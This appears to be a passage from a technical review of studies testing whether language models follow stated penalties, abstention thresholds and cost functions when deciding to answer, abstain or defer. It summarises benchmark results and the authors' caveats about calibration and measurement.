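GPT-4o's results suggest that chaining may help a model apply the decision rule without fixing its calibration. On GPQA, its score rose from −3.21 to −0.05 at a penalty of 8, but only from −1.41 to −1.12 at a penalty of 4. This would make sense if it usually reported about 85% confidence, which is below the 88.9% needed to answer at a penalty of 8 but above the 80% needed at a penalty of 4. It would then be following the rule in both cases, but losing points at the lower penalty because it got only about half of the questions right.

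### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

A tester can tell these failures apart directly by asking the model for its confidence in each answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* does this with a framework called RiskEval, which tests ten models on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond, and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points, so the confidence threshold for answering ranges from 9% to 99%. The prompt states the penalty but leaves the model to work out the threshold.

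The study scores each decision against the rule "answer if the stated confidence c is at least λ/(1 + λ)", where λ is the penalty. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the rule. Normalised regret also measures how bad the mismatches are:

$$\text{normalised regret}=\begin{cases}\left|c-\dfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right| & \text{if the decision breaks the rule}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

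Suppose the penalty λ is 10, which makes the threshold 90.9%. A model answers three questions with stated confidence of 95%, 85% and 60%, and abstains on a fourth at 40%. Two of the four decisions match the rule, so policy consistency is 50%. The two mismatched answers fall below the threshold by 0.059 and 0.309, which averages to 0.092 over all four questions. Multiplying by 1 + λ converts this to a loss of about 1 expected point per question, based on the model's stated confidence.

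The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. This was particularly clear for GPT-5 nano on GPQA. At penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 67.5%, far below the lowest threshold for answering (90.9%), and only 0.5% of its decisions matched the rule.

Average stated confidence also stayed nearly constant as the penalty rose, so the models probably didn't inflate their estimates, unlike the small models in Yamin and colleagues' cost benchmark, which may have done so. The failure seems to occur when the models use their estimates to decide whether to answer.

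A second prompt told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but it changed almost nothing. This prompt still asked for the model's "best answer", which may encourage answering, and left the model to work out how confident was enough. The result shows that a general reminder is too weak, but models might still follow an explicit threshold such as "abstain below 91%".

### When following the rule still loses points

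RiskEval also calculates what each model would have scored if the tester had applied the rule to the model's stated confidence. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + λ, and abstaining on every question again scores zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the rule applied |
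|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.1% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 93.5% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, by between 0.31 and 0.69. The paper takes this as evidence that the models' confidence reports contain useful information that the models fail to use. However, all ten still scored below zero, so declining every question, regardless of confidence, would have scored higher. Much of the gain on this benchmark comes from answering fewer questions, since most of the answers are wrong.

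GPQA is a slightly better test of whether stated confidence shows which answers are worth giving. At the same high penalties, three of the ten models scored above zero with the rule, but the highest score was only 0.007. On GSM8K, the rule lowered GPT-5 nano's score from 0.434 to 0.425 across all penalties, because the model's accuracy was much higher than its average confidence of 81%.

The main objection to tests of this kind is that a model's stated confidence may be wrong. If it is, the policy computed from it may not be the best one, and a model that departs from that policy may not be making a mistake.

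The objection is correct about scores but weaker against the claim that models don't follow the stated payoffs, because whether a choice follows them depends on the model's own confidence. High policy consistency doesn't imply good judgement either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency in the table, but its score was still the lowest when the tester applied the rule, because it was very confident in many wrong answers.

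The paper lists a stronger version of this objection among its limitations, which is that the confidence a model reports may not be the belief that guides its choice. Qwen3-Next reports 93.5% confidence on average and has very low regret, so a reporting error of a few percentage points could explain most of its answers. GPT-5 nano would have to be more than 90% sure of nearly all its answers while reporting about 50%, which is hard to believe. The evidence of non-compliance is therefore much stronger for GPT-5 nano than for Qwen3-Next.

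*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models without relying on their stated confidence. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam set MedQA, and wrong answers carried penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100. The prompts allowed abstention and asked for the highest expected score, so risk aversion or a misunderstanding of the goal is unlikely to explain the models' choices. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others.

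At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question. Answering everything would make sense under that penalty only if the model were more than 99% sure of nearly every answer. The models therefore either disregarded the penalty or were far too confident. The confidence levels that models reported in RiskEval make it more likely that at least some of them disregarded the penalty.

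Prompts can have a large effect on whether a model answers. A sentence about scoring cut GPT-5 mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 63% to under 2%. Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none is therefore too broad. They go on to train models with penalties.

### Paying the model to abstain

If penalties do so little, a reward for abstaining might do more. In principle the two are interchangeable. If a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, answering is better when

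$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where p is the probability that the answer is right. A larger β and a larger γ both raise the threshold. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested whether they have the same effect on GPT-5 mini, using PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Whenever the model abstained, a second prompt made it give its best guess. This showed how many of the answers it withheld would have been right.

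| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Right answers it gave | Wrong answers it gave | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 90.0% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 94.2% | 60.0% | 44.5% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 90.6% | 52.6% | 42.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never answer | 67.7% | 22.4% | 28.5% |

The second column shows the probability above which the model should answer. The third shows the share of the model's right answers that it gave before the second prompt, and the fourth shows the same share for its wrong answers.

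The payoffs in the last two rows both call for declining almost every question. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made no noticeable difference to how often GPT-5 mini declined, but raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 made a large difference. A model that worked out the threshold would have responded to both changes, so GPT-5 mini seems to react to how attractive abstaining sounds.

Even when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer, so that the model should have abstained however confident it was, it still gave two thirds of the answers it had right. The figures in that row imply that it answered roughly four questions in ten. Poor calibration can't explain this, just as it couldn't in Wu and colleagues' setting where answering was never the better choice.

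Zong and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by the same amount and found hardly any change. The formula requires this, but a model that ignored the sizes of the payoffs would give the same result.

The full I-CALM prompt combines a request for confidence, a reward for abstaining, and five principles about honest communication, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini abstained selectively, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and giving 81% of its right ones. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of questions instead of 56%, and the share of given answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%.

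Removing the principles from the prompt while keeping the payoffs unchanged raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 68%. The threshold is 70% in both prompts, so a model that compared its confidence with the payoffs would have answered the same questions, unless the principles also lowered its confidence. The full prompt makes GPT-5 mini more selective, but this doesn't show that the model follows the payoffs.

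Under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini would have scored more by declining every question, even with the full prompt. With that prompt, 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, so each was worth an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points, compared with 0.4 for abstaining. Its score over the whole test would have been about 0.34 points per question. The other two models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, would also have scored more by declining everything. The models got better at choosing which questions to answer but, like the four models on SimpleQA, still answered too many.

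### Naming the threshold

In the tests with penalties, the model usually has to work out the confidence threshold for answering before it can apply it. Kumaran and colleagues removed that step by telling four models to answer if they were more than T% confident, and otherwise to output a code that passed the question to an all-knowing model. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice.

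This design addresses the calibration objection more directly than RiskEval's. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities in an earlier run, before any mention of abstaining. They then used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale those probabilities to match how often the answers were right. Abstaining whenever the rescaled confidence was below T would therefore be close to the best policy available from that signal.

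All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, although the researchers had to find a wording that worked for Gemma 3 27B. Abstention also depended on confidence. For GPT-4o, a statistical model that included the threshold explained 11% of the variation in abstention, and adding confidence raised this to 24%. So GPT-4o was not simply declining more questions at random as the threshold rose.

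But its threshold was far from the instructed one. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the fitted rule for GPT-4o is that it abstains half the time when

$$T = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with both quantities in percent. A compliant model would have a weight of 1 in place of 1.80 and no constant. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o reaches the halfway point when T is only about 46%. It should still be answering every such question, and should go on doing so until T reaches 80%. At 54% confidence, the halfway point is near T = 0, so the model often abstains even when the instruction asks it to answer almost anything.

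GPT-4o also switches from answering to abstaining very gradually as T rises. At a fixed level of confidence, the fitted curve implies that T must rise by about 86 percentage points to move the model from abstaining 20% of the time to 80%. Part of the reason may be that the prompt told GPT-4o to rate its confidence without writing the rating down. The model had to reply with a single number, so it could not reason in writing as it would in ordinary use.

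The weight on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models give different importance to errors and to needless abstentions. Measurement error could also explain some of the variation. Gemma's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. If it was also a noisy measure of whatever Gemma used to decide, the fitted weight would be too low even if Gemma followed the instruction well. A model with a weight near 1 could still fail to follow the instruction, because the constant can shift its threshold.

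Rescaling the confidence improves the computed policy, but it replaces the model's own belief with the tester's correction of it. If GPT-4o believed it was right 50% of the time when the rescaled figure was 80%, abstaining at T = 60 would follow the instruction but still lose points. The study also collected confidence in words, which predicted abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, so no single measure of confidence in this experiment captures everything the models used to decide.

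GPT-4o was much more cautious here than in Wu and colleagues' test, where stating a penalty of 8 only improved its GPQA score from −3.34 to −3.21. Similarly, GPT-5 mini declined most SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but kept answering Humanity's Last Exam questions under heavy penalties. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to admit ignorance of obscure facts more than to give up on exam problems. Another is that Kumaran and colleagues stated the confidence threshold for answering, while most of the exam tests left the model to calculate it. Asking the same exam questions once with a penalty of 9 and once with "answer only if you are more than 90% sure" would show how much having to calculate the threshold matters.

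## Does a higher abstention rate show that a model follows the threshold?

The instruction "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure" gives a model both a threshold and permission to decline. If the model then declines more questions, it may be responding to either one.

A tester could easily mistake frequent abstention for following a threshold. In an earlier phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o no threshold. They told it that some multiple-choice questions might have no correct answer, and that it could pass if it saw no clearly correct one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, although all of them had a correct answer. The fitted curve puts its cutoff at about 77% confidence. If the prompt had also stated a threshold of 75%, the same replies would have looked like good compliance, and the tester would have discovered the mistake only by changing the threshold.

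### Two reply formats, several thresholds

Moon varied the threshold and the reply format separately. The main test covers 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. There are three from each of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. In each family, the first checkpoint was trained on worked examples, the second was trained further on preferred and rejected answers, and the third is the released model.

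Half of the 1,000 short questions come from PopQA and half from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The rule is the one Kalai and colleagues tested, with partial credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%". For 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

| Mean abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
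|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models therefore responded to the presence of a rule but hardly to its threshold.

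The accuracy of the remaining answers also suggests that higher thresholds did not make the models more selective, since greater selectivity should have raised it. With the line, the models were right on 82% of the questions they answered at a threshold of 50%, 84% at 75% and 81% at 90%.

A flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changes a compliant model's decision only on questions where it puts its chance of being right between those values. A model that gives almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should decline them at every threshold in the table. The released OLMo 3 model would have to give its answers less than a 50% chance on 483 of the 500 questions. That is possible, since it got only 32% of those questions right when it had to answer. But when Moon asked how likely its answers were to be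 right, it reported at least 90% for 93% of them. Its flat abstention rate therefore fits the rule only if its reported confidence is far above the belief it acts on.

### The same threshold in other words

Moon also reworded the prompt while keeping the threshold at 75%, and tried one prompt that allowed abstention without giving a threshold.

| Prompt | Mean abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
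| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
| A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" below 75%; it earns 0.75, a right answer 1, a wrong one 0 | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer (no threshold) | 55% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

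A model that followed the 75% threshold would abstain equally often under the six prompts that state or imply it, unless the wording changed the model's beliefs. Instead, the abstention rate ranged from 9% to 91%. One of the prompts that stated the threshold most plainly led to 10% abstention, while a request with no threshold led to 55%.

The four prompts that give the model exact words for declining have the four highest abstention rates. These small models may follow "say 'I don't know'" more readily than "abstain", which leaves them to work out what to write. The "I abstain" line both supplies the words and restricts the format of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. But asking for a short reply lowered abstention, so the format restriction is unlikely to explain the jump to 91%.

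An extra answer option can have a similar effect in newer models. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave true/false logic problems to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's output described its use of the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

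Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. They take the models' accuracy of about 66% as evidence that the models could have answered. However, guessing would get 50% right, and under a stated threshold of 75%, a model that estimated a 66% chance of being right on each of these questions should decline them all.

Many of the abstentions may have been wrong answers to the logic problem rather than expressions of doubt about the model's own ability. The datasets contain problems whose correct label is "Unknown" because the premises don't determine the answer, although the main test excluded them. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the problem in at least 94.6% of cases. On ordinary four-option questions, the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time, so the effect of an extra option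 also depends on the kind of question.

### Decisions that no fixed belief allows

Suppose a model declines to name the director of a film when the threshold is 50%, then names one when the threshold is 90%. If it followed the rule both times, its confidence in the answer was at most 50% in the first case and more than 90% in the second, so no single level of confidence fits both decisions.

Moon's monotonicity test counts such conflicts at thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%, using the rule without the "I abstain" line. Five decisions to answer or decline can form 32 patterns. Only six are consistent with a fixed belief, because once the model declines, it must keep declining as the threshold rises. On average across checkpoints, 13.5% of questions had one of the other 26 patterns. The share ranged from 1.4% for an early OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3 model.

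A model can have a low share of violations without following the threshold. The OLMo 2 checkpoint answered almost everything, so it had few chances to reverse a decision. With the "I abstain" line, the models declined nearly every question at every threshold, so the average share of violations was only 2.0%.

The violations could also occur when a model follows the rule both times. A strict threshold might lead it to recall the facts differently and become more confident.

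Noise could also cause reversals. Moon set the models to give their most likely reply, so repeating a prompt gives the same decision, but a small change to the prompt, such as a new threshold, can reverse a close decision. In a separate test with random sampling, the released OLMo 3 model made the same decision all five times on only 45 of 100 questions. If a model were equally likely to answer or decline at each of the five thresholds, 81% of its patterns (26/32) would be violations. Behavior like this on half of the questions would be enough to produce a violation rate of about 40%.

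The fall in average abstention is harder to explain by noise. If a model followed the threshold and its beliefs varied randomly, but in the same way at every threshold, it would abstain at least as often at 90% as at 50%. The released OLMo 3 model instead declined 80% of questions at 50% and only 68% at 90%. Either the higher threshold raised its confidence or the model responded to the number in the wrong direction.

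### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. Moon's probe supplies one. It shows the model a question and the model's own earlier answer, states that the answer has a c% chance of being correct, and adds the rule with a threshold of t%. The model then either gives the answer or abstains.

Let G(c, t) be the probability that the model chooses to give the answer. The responsiveness score compares thresholds of 50% and 90%:

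$$E=\operatorname*{mean}_{c\in\{60,70,80,85\}}\big[G(c,50)-G(c,90)\big]-\operatorname*{mean}_{c\in\{20,40,95\}}\big[G(c,50)-G(c,90)\big]$$

When c is between 60 and 85, the model should give the answer at the lower threshold and withhold it at the higher one. When c is 20, 40 or 95, it should make the same decision at both. Subtracting the second average stops a model from scoring well just by withholding more answers regardless of c. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

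The 12 checkpoints had an average score of 0.037. A model that switches gradually from withholding answers to giving them gets a low score even if it switches around the right point, so Moon also estimated the probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to give or withhold the answer. For the released OLMo 3 model, this point rose only from 55% to 68% as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. A model that followed the rule would always give an answer with a stated 80% chance of being right when the threshold was 50%, and never when it was 90%. The fitted curves imply that the OLMo 3 model gives such an answer about 76% of the time at the 50% threshold and 64% of the time at the 90% threshold.

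Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave roughly equal weight to the probability stated in the prompt and to their own assessment of the answer, so their low scores could be partly due to their using a different probability from the stated one. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, so a failure to apply the threshold is more likely in its case.

Removing the question and answer from the probe raised the average score to 0.182 and the Tulu 3 checkpoints' scores from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. The models in Wu and colleagues' study also handled payoffs much better in a plain gamble than in an exam question.

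Moon also tested other open models as an extra check. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the full probe, above the 0.30 that Moon had set in advance as a clear sign of applying the threshold. But when they answered questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

A model can pass the probe by comparing two numbers in the prompt, but with an ordinary question it has to come up with one of those numbers itself before it can compare them. Both models had some of the information they needed. When Moon asked them whether an answer was correct, Qwen3-14B rated a right answer above a wrong one 88% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 85% of the time. So they may have failed to apply the threshold to these assessments.

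These two models may also have had confidence between 50% and 90% in very few of their answers. If so, even following the threshold perfectly would hardly change their abstention rates. For Qwen3-14B, this would require confidence above 90% in about a third of its answers and below 50% in nearly all the rest. The two models' passes are also tentative, because the probe used only 20 questions for them and Phi-4 barely reached the passing mark.

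### Which questions the models decline

A model with a flat abstention rate might still decline the right questions. To check this, Moon compared each model's decisions with its reported confidence. On average, the checkpoints answered only 6 percentage points more often when their reported confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. The difference would be 100 points for a model that followed the threshold based on its reported confidence.

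A model's decisions can agree with its reported confidence even if it ignores the threshold. The released Tulu 3 model's decisions matched its reported confidence on 96% of questions at both the 75% and 90% thresholds. But it almost always reported at least 90% confidence and almost always answered, so it could have reached 96% without using the threshold.

Moon also compared the models' choices with a simple baseline that declines the same number of questions, starting with those whose answers the model rates least likely to be correct. For every 100 abstentions, the models gave up about 7 more correct answers than the baseline did. But the difference falls to about 1 when the comparison includes only questions where the model's answer stayed the same between prompts, and some checkpoints chose better than the baseline.

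The result also depends on what counts as an abstention. Moon's main grader, a Qwen language model, counted any reply that didn't really attempt an answer. A simpler check counted only replies with a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. Without the "I abstain" line, mean abstention at the 75% threshold was about 20% by the grader's count and 14% by the check's. On the four checkpoints with enough abstentions to compare, about 10 right answers were lost per 100 abstentions with the grader and about 30 with the check.

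The simpler check also changes the monotonicity results, with violation shares of 32% to 54% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for the others. The grader is probably more accurate, since it matched 97% of Moon's final labels in a random sample, compared with 84% for the check. With the "I abstain" line, the two methods disagreed on 0.4% of replies at a threshold of 75%, so the choice of method is unlikely to explain why abstention stayed flat in that format.

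### Do the results extend to other models?

Abstention had little room to rise with the "I abstain" line, because it was already 93% at the lowest threshold. Four of the other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had more room:

| Abstention with the "I abstain" line | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 49% | 50% |
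| Granite 3.3 8B | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 38% | 40% | 41% |

None of them abstained much more at the higher thresholds, so a lack of room to abstain more can't be the whole explanation. The evidence on reasoning is weaker. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained 3 points more at the 90% threshold than at the 75% threshold, but the 95% interval, based on only 100 questions, runs from −6 to 12 points.

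OLMo 2 32B's good score probably comes more from its knowledge than from following the threshold. Without the "I abstain" line, it earned 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 75%, where declining every question earns zero. But it didn't decline more questions when the threshold was higher. It declined 40% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%.

Not all models show the flat response. GPT-4o and most of the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But a model whose abstention rate rises can still be far from following the threshold. Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had only four options, so its best guess should have cleared that threshold every time.

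### Penalties when no option is right

A test from October 2026 can be used to compare the effects of penalty size and the form of the instruction in commercial models. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and removed the right option from each. The model could pick one of the remaining options or abstain. The prompt set the score at 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −0.5, −1 or −2 for a wrong answer.

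The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option. It covers only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times when the right option was still among the choices, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the errors. In the first three columns of results, the prompt includes the instruction "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, told to maximise expected score | Penalty 1, told to abstain if unsure |
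|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 22.8% |

Changing the penalty moved these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, while changing the instruction moved them by 8 to 30. Kim and Jung conclude that the form of the instruction has the larger effect, which is right for these prompts but doesn't show that the models ignored the penalty. The penalties imply thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that detects that the right answer is missing should abstain at all three, so a compliant model's rate wouldn't change either. The instruction about missing answers also includes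 the useful information that there may be no correct option, which the other two instructions omit.

Some wrong choices could be reasonable under the instruction to maximise expected score. A model might treat the question as containing a typing error and guess which option the examiner intended. At a penalty of 1, that guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of earning the points.

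The explicit warning removes this reason for picking a wrong option, but the models still picked wrong options. In one example, GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that a sum was about 1.582, noted that the closest remaining option was 1.618, and chose it. Under the same warning, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% of the time, so the problem isn't limited to small models. A fairer comparison of wording and penalty size would use questions that still have a right answer, but one the model isn't certain of, and would test a wider range of penalties.

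### What an evaluation should report

Moon recommends reporting the abstention rate together with how decisions change with the threshold, which questions the model answers compared with another policy that answers equally many, and how the tester counted abstentions. The 12 checkpoints' abstention rate barely changed with the threshold: it was 93%, 91% and 92% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Reporting only the 91% would make them sound cautious.

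A test should include a threshold low enough that the model ought to answer nearly every question, since GPT-4o's excessive caution is clearest at 10%. It should keep the wording the same across thresholds and repeat the whole set in several wordings. A version that permits abstention but gives no threshold would show how much the permission alone affects the abstention rate.

An evaluation that uses the monotonicity test should report violations alongside how much the model's decisions vary at a fixed threshold. A tester can estimate this variation by slightly rewording the prompt at one threshold and counting how many decisions change. If rewording changes as many decisions as changing the threshold does, the violations are weak evidence that the model is not following the threshold.

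## Can a model adopt an instructed cost function, and can it describe the one it uses?

A clinic can tell a model that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's decisions change when the clinic changes that figure, the model is responding to the stated costs, but it may still be treating a missed case as three times as bad instead of ten. The clinic could also ask the model which costs it uses, but would need a way to check the answer.

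Both checks require an estimate of the costs that the model acts on. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues estimated these costs from the model's decisions. They used the same four medical conditions and four models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5) as in their study of reported beliefs.

### Working backwards from decisions to costs

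As in that study, the model reports in one conversation the probability p that a patient has the condition, and makes its decision in another. In the second, it says whether it can tell if the patient is likely to have the condition, and what it would answer if it had to choose. If it says it can't tell, the study counts that as deferring. Otherwise its answer is a diagnosis of ill or not ill.

Each action has an expected loss:

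$$L_{\text{ill}}=(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad L_{\text{not ill}}=p\,c_{FN},\qquad L_{\text{defer}}=c_{\text{defer}}$$

To allow for some randomness, the study uses a multinomial logit, which applies the discrete-choice formula from Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment to three actions:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-L_a/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{-L_b/\beta}}$$

Here β sets the amount of noise. The study then finds the three costs that make the model's decisions most probable. Economists call the underlying idea random utility theory. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews its use with language models, including estimates of what the models would pay for features of a hotel room.

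Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.4, and the model gives a patient a 15% chance of being ill. The expected losses are 0.85 for diagnosing illness, 0.6 for ruling it out and 0.4 for deferring. The model defers 41% of the time when the noise β is 1, and 87% of the time when β is 0.1. Costs of 10, 40 and 4 with β = 1 also give 87%, because multiplying the costs and the noise by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell large costs from low noise by looking at the decisions, but we can infer the ratios between the costs. Under both sets of costs, a missed case costs 4 times as much as a false alarm, and a deferral 0.4 times as much. The study fixes β at 1 and reports only these ratios.

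The ratios still depend on what the model believes. Here are four hypothetical decisions with two possible sets of beliefs behind them:

| Patient | Decision | Belief, version 1 | Belief, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not ill | 5% | 10% |
| B | Defer | 15% | 30% |
| C | Defer | 50% | 70% |
| D | Ill | 70% | 90% |

If a model switches from "not ill" to deferring at a belief of t₁, and from deferring to "ill" at t₂, setting the expected losses equal at each switch gives

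$$\frac{c_{\text{defer}}}{c_{FP}}=1-t_2,\qquad \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}}=\frac{1-t_2}{t_1}$$

If each switch is placed halfway between neighbouring patients, the switches in version 1 are at 10% and 60%, so a missed case costs 4 times as much as a false alarm. In version 2, they are at 20% and 80%, so the two errors cost the same.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested how sensitive the fitted ratios are to errors in the reported beliefs. Random noise that moved beliefs by about 10% on average changed the median ratios by at most 2.5% in the baseline condition, and averaging five reports per patient changed them by less than 2%. These checks rule out random error as a serious problem, but the ratios would still be wrong if a model's reports were consistently too low, as in the table. The group also tested whether reports leave out information that the decisions reveal, which is relevant to this risk.

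A different problem arises when a model almost always defers, as some did when the prompt stated no costs. The fitted cost of deferring is then close to zero, and few diagnoses are left for estimating how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

### Asking the model for its costs

To compare with these fitted costs, the study asked each model to state numerical costs for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral, once for the condition in general and once for a specific patient. In all four models, the stated weight on missed cases was often larger than the fitted one. The two versions of GPT-5 also tended to overstate the cost of deferring.

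An exaggerated ratio doesn't necessarily change many decisions. In a choice between acting and holding back, doubling the ratio from 10 to 20 only lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 4.8%. A more useful comparison is how many of the model's decisions each set of costs predicts, when combined with the model's reported beliefs:

| Model | Costs stated for the condition | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to the decisions |
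|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the study estimated and scored them on the same decisions. The advantage is probably only a few percentage points, because the three costs amount to two cutoffs on the probability scale, which can't adapt much to the quirks of 200 patients. It could explain all of the gap between Llama's fitted costs and the costs it stated for specific patients, but not the gaps of more than 30 points for DeepSeek-R1 and more than 50 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Fitting the costs on half the patients and scoring them on the other half would remove this advantage.

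Fitted costs have another advantage that this check wouldn't remove. If a model defers on 80% of patients, costs that put deferral close to zero will match about 80% of its decisions, even if they are uninformative about how it weighs the two errors. This may have happened with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose fitted costs for diabetes matched 98.6% of its decisions while its stated costs matched none. A model can get such a low score by overstating one number. For example, with stated costs of 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed case and 1 for a deferral, deferring is never better than diagnosing illness, so those costs predict no deferrals. Even without diabetes, the costs this model stated for each condition matched about 32% of its decisions, compared with 77% for the fitted costs. A fairer baseline would be a rule that always predicts the model's most common decision.

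Stated costs sometimes match more of a model's decisions than the fitted costs do. This can happen even on the same data, because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of matches. The costs stated for specific patients matched more decisions in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and condition, three of which involved Llama. On heart disease, they matched 68% of Llama's decisions, compared with 49.5% for the fitted costs. Llama's low scores may therefore be due less to poor self-description than to decisions that no set of costs fits well.

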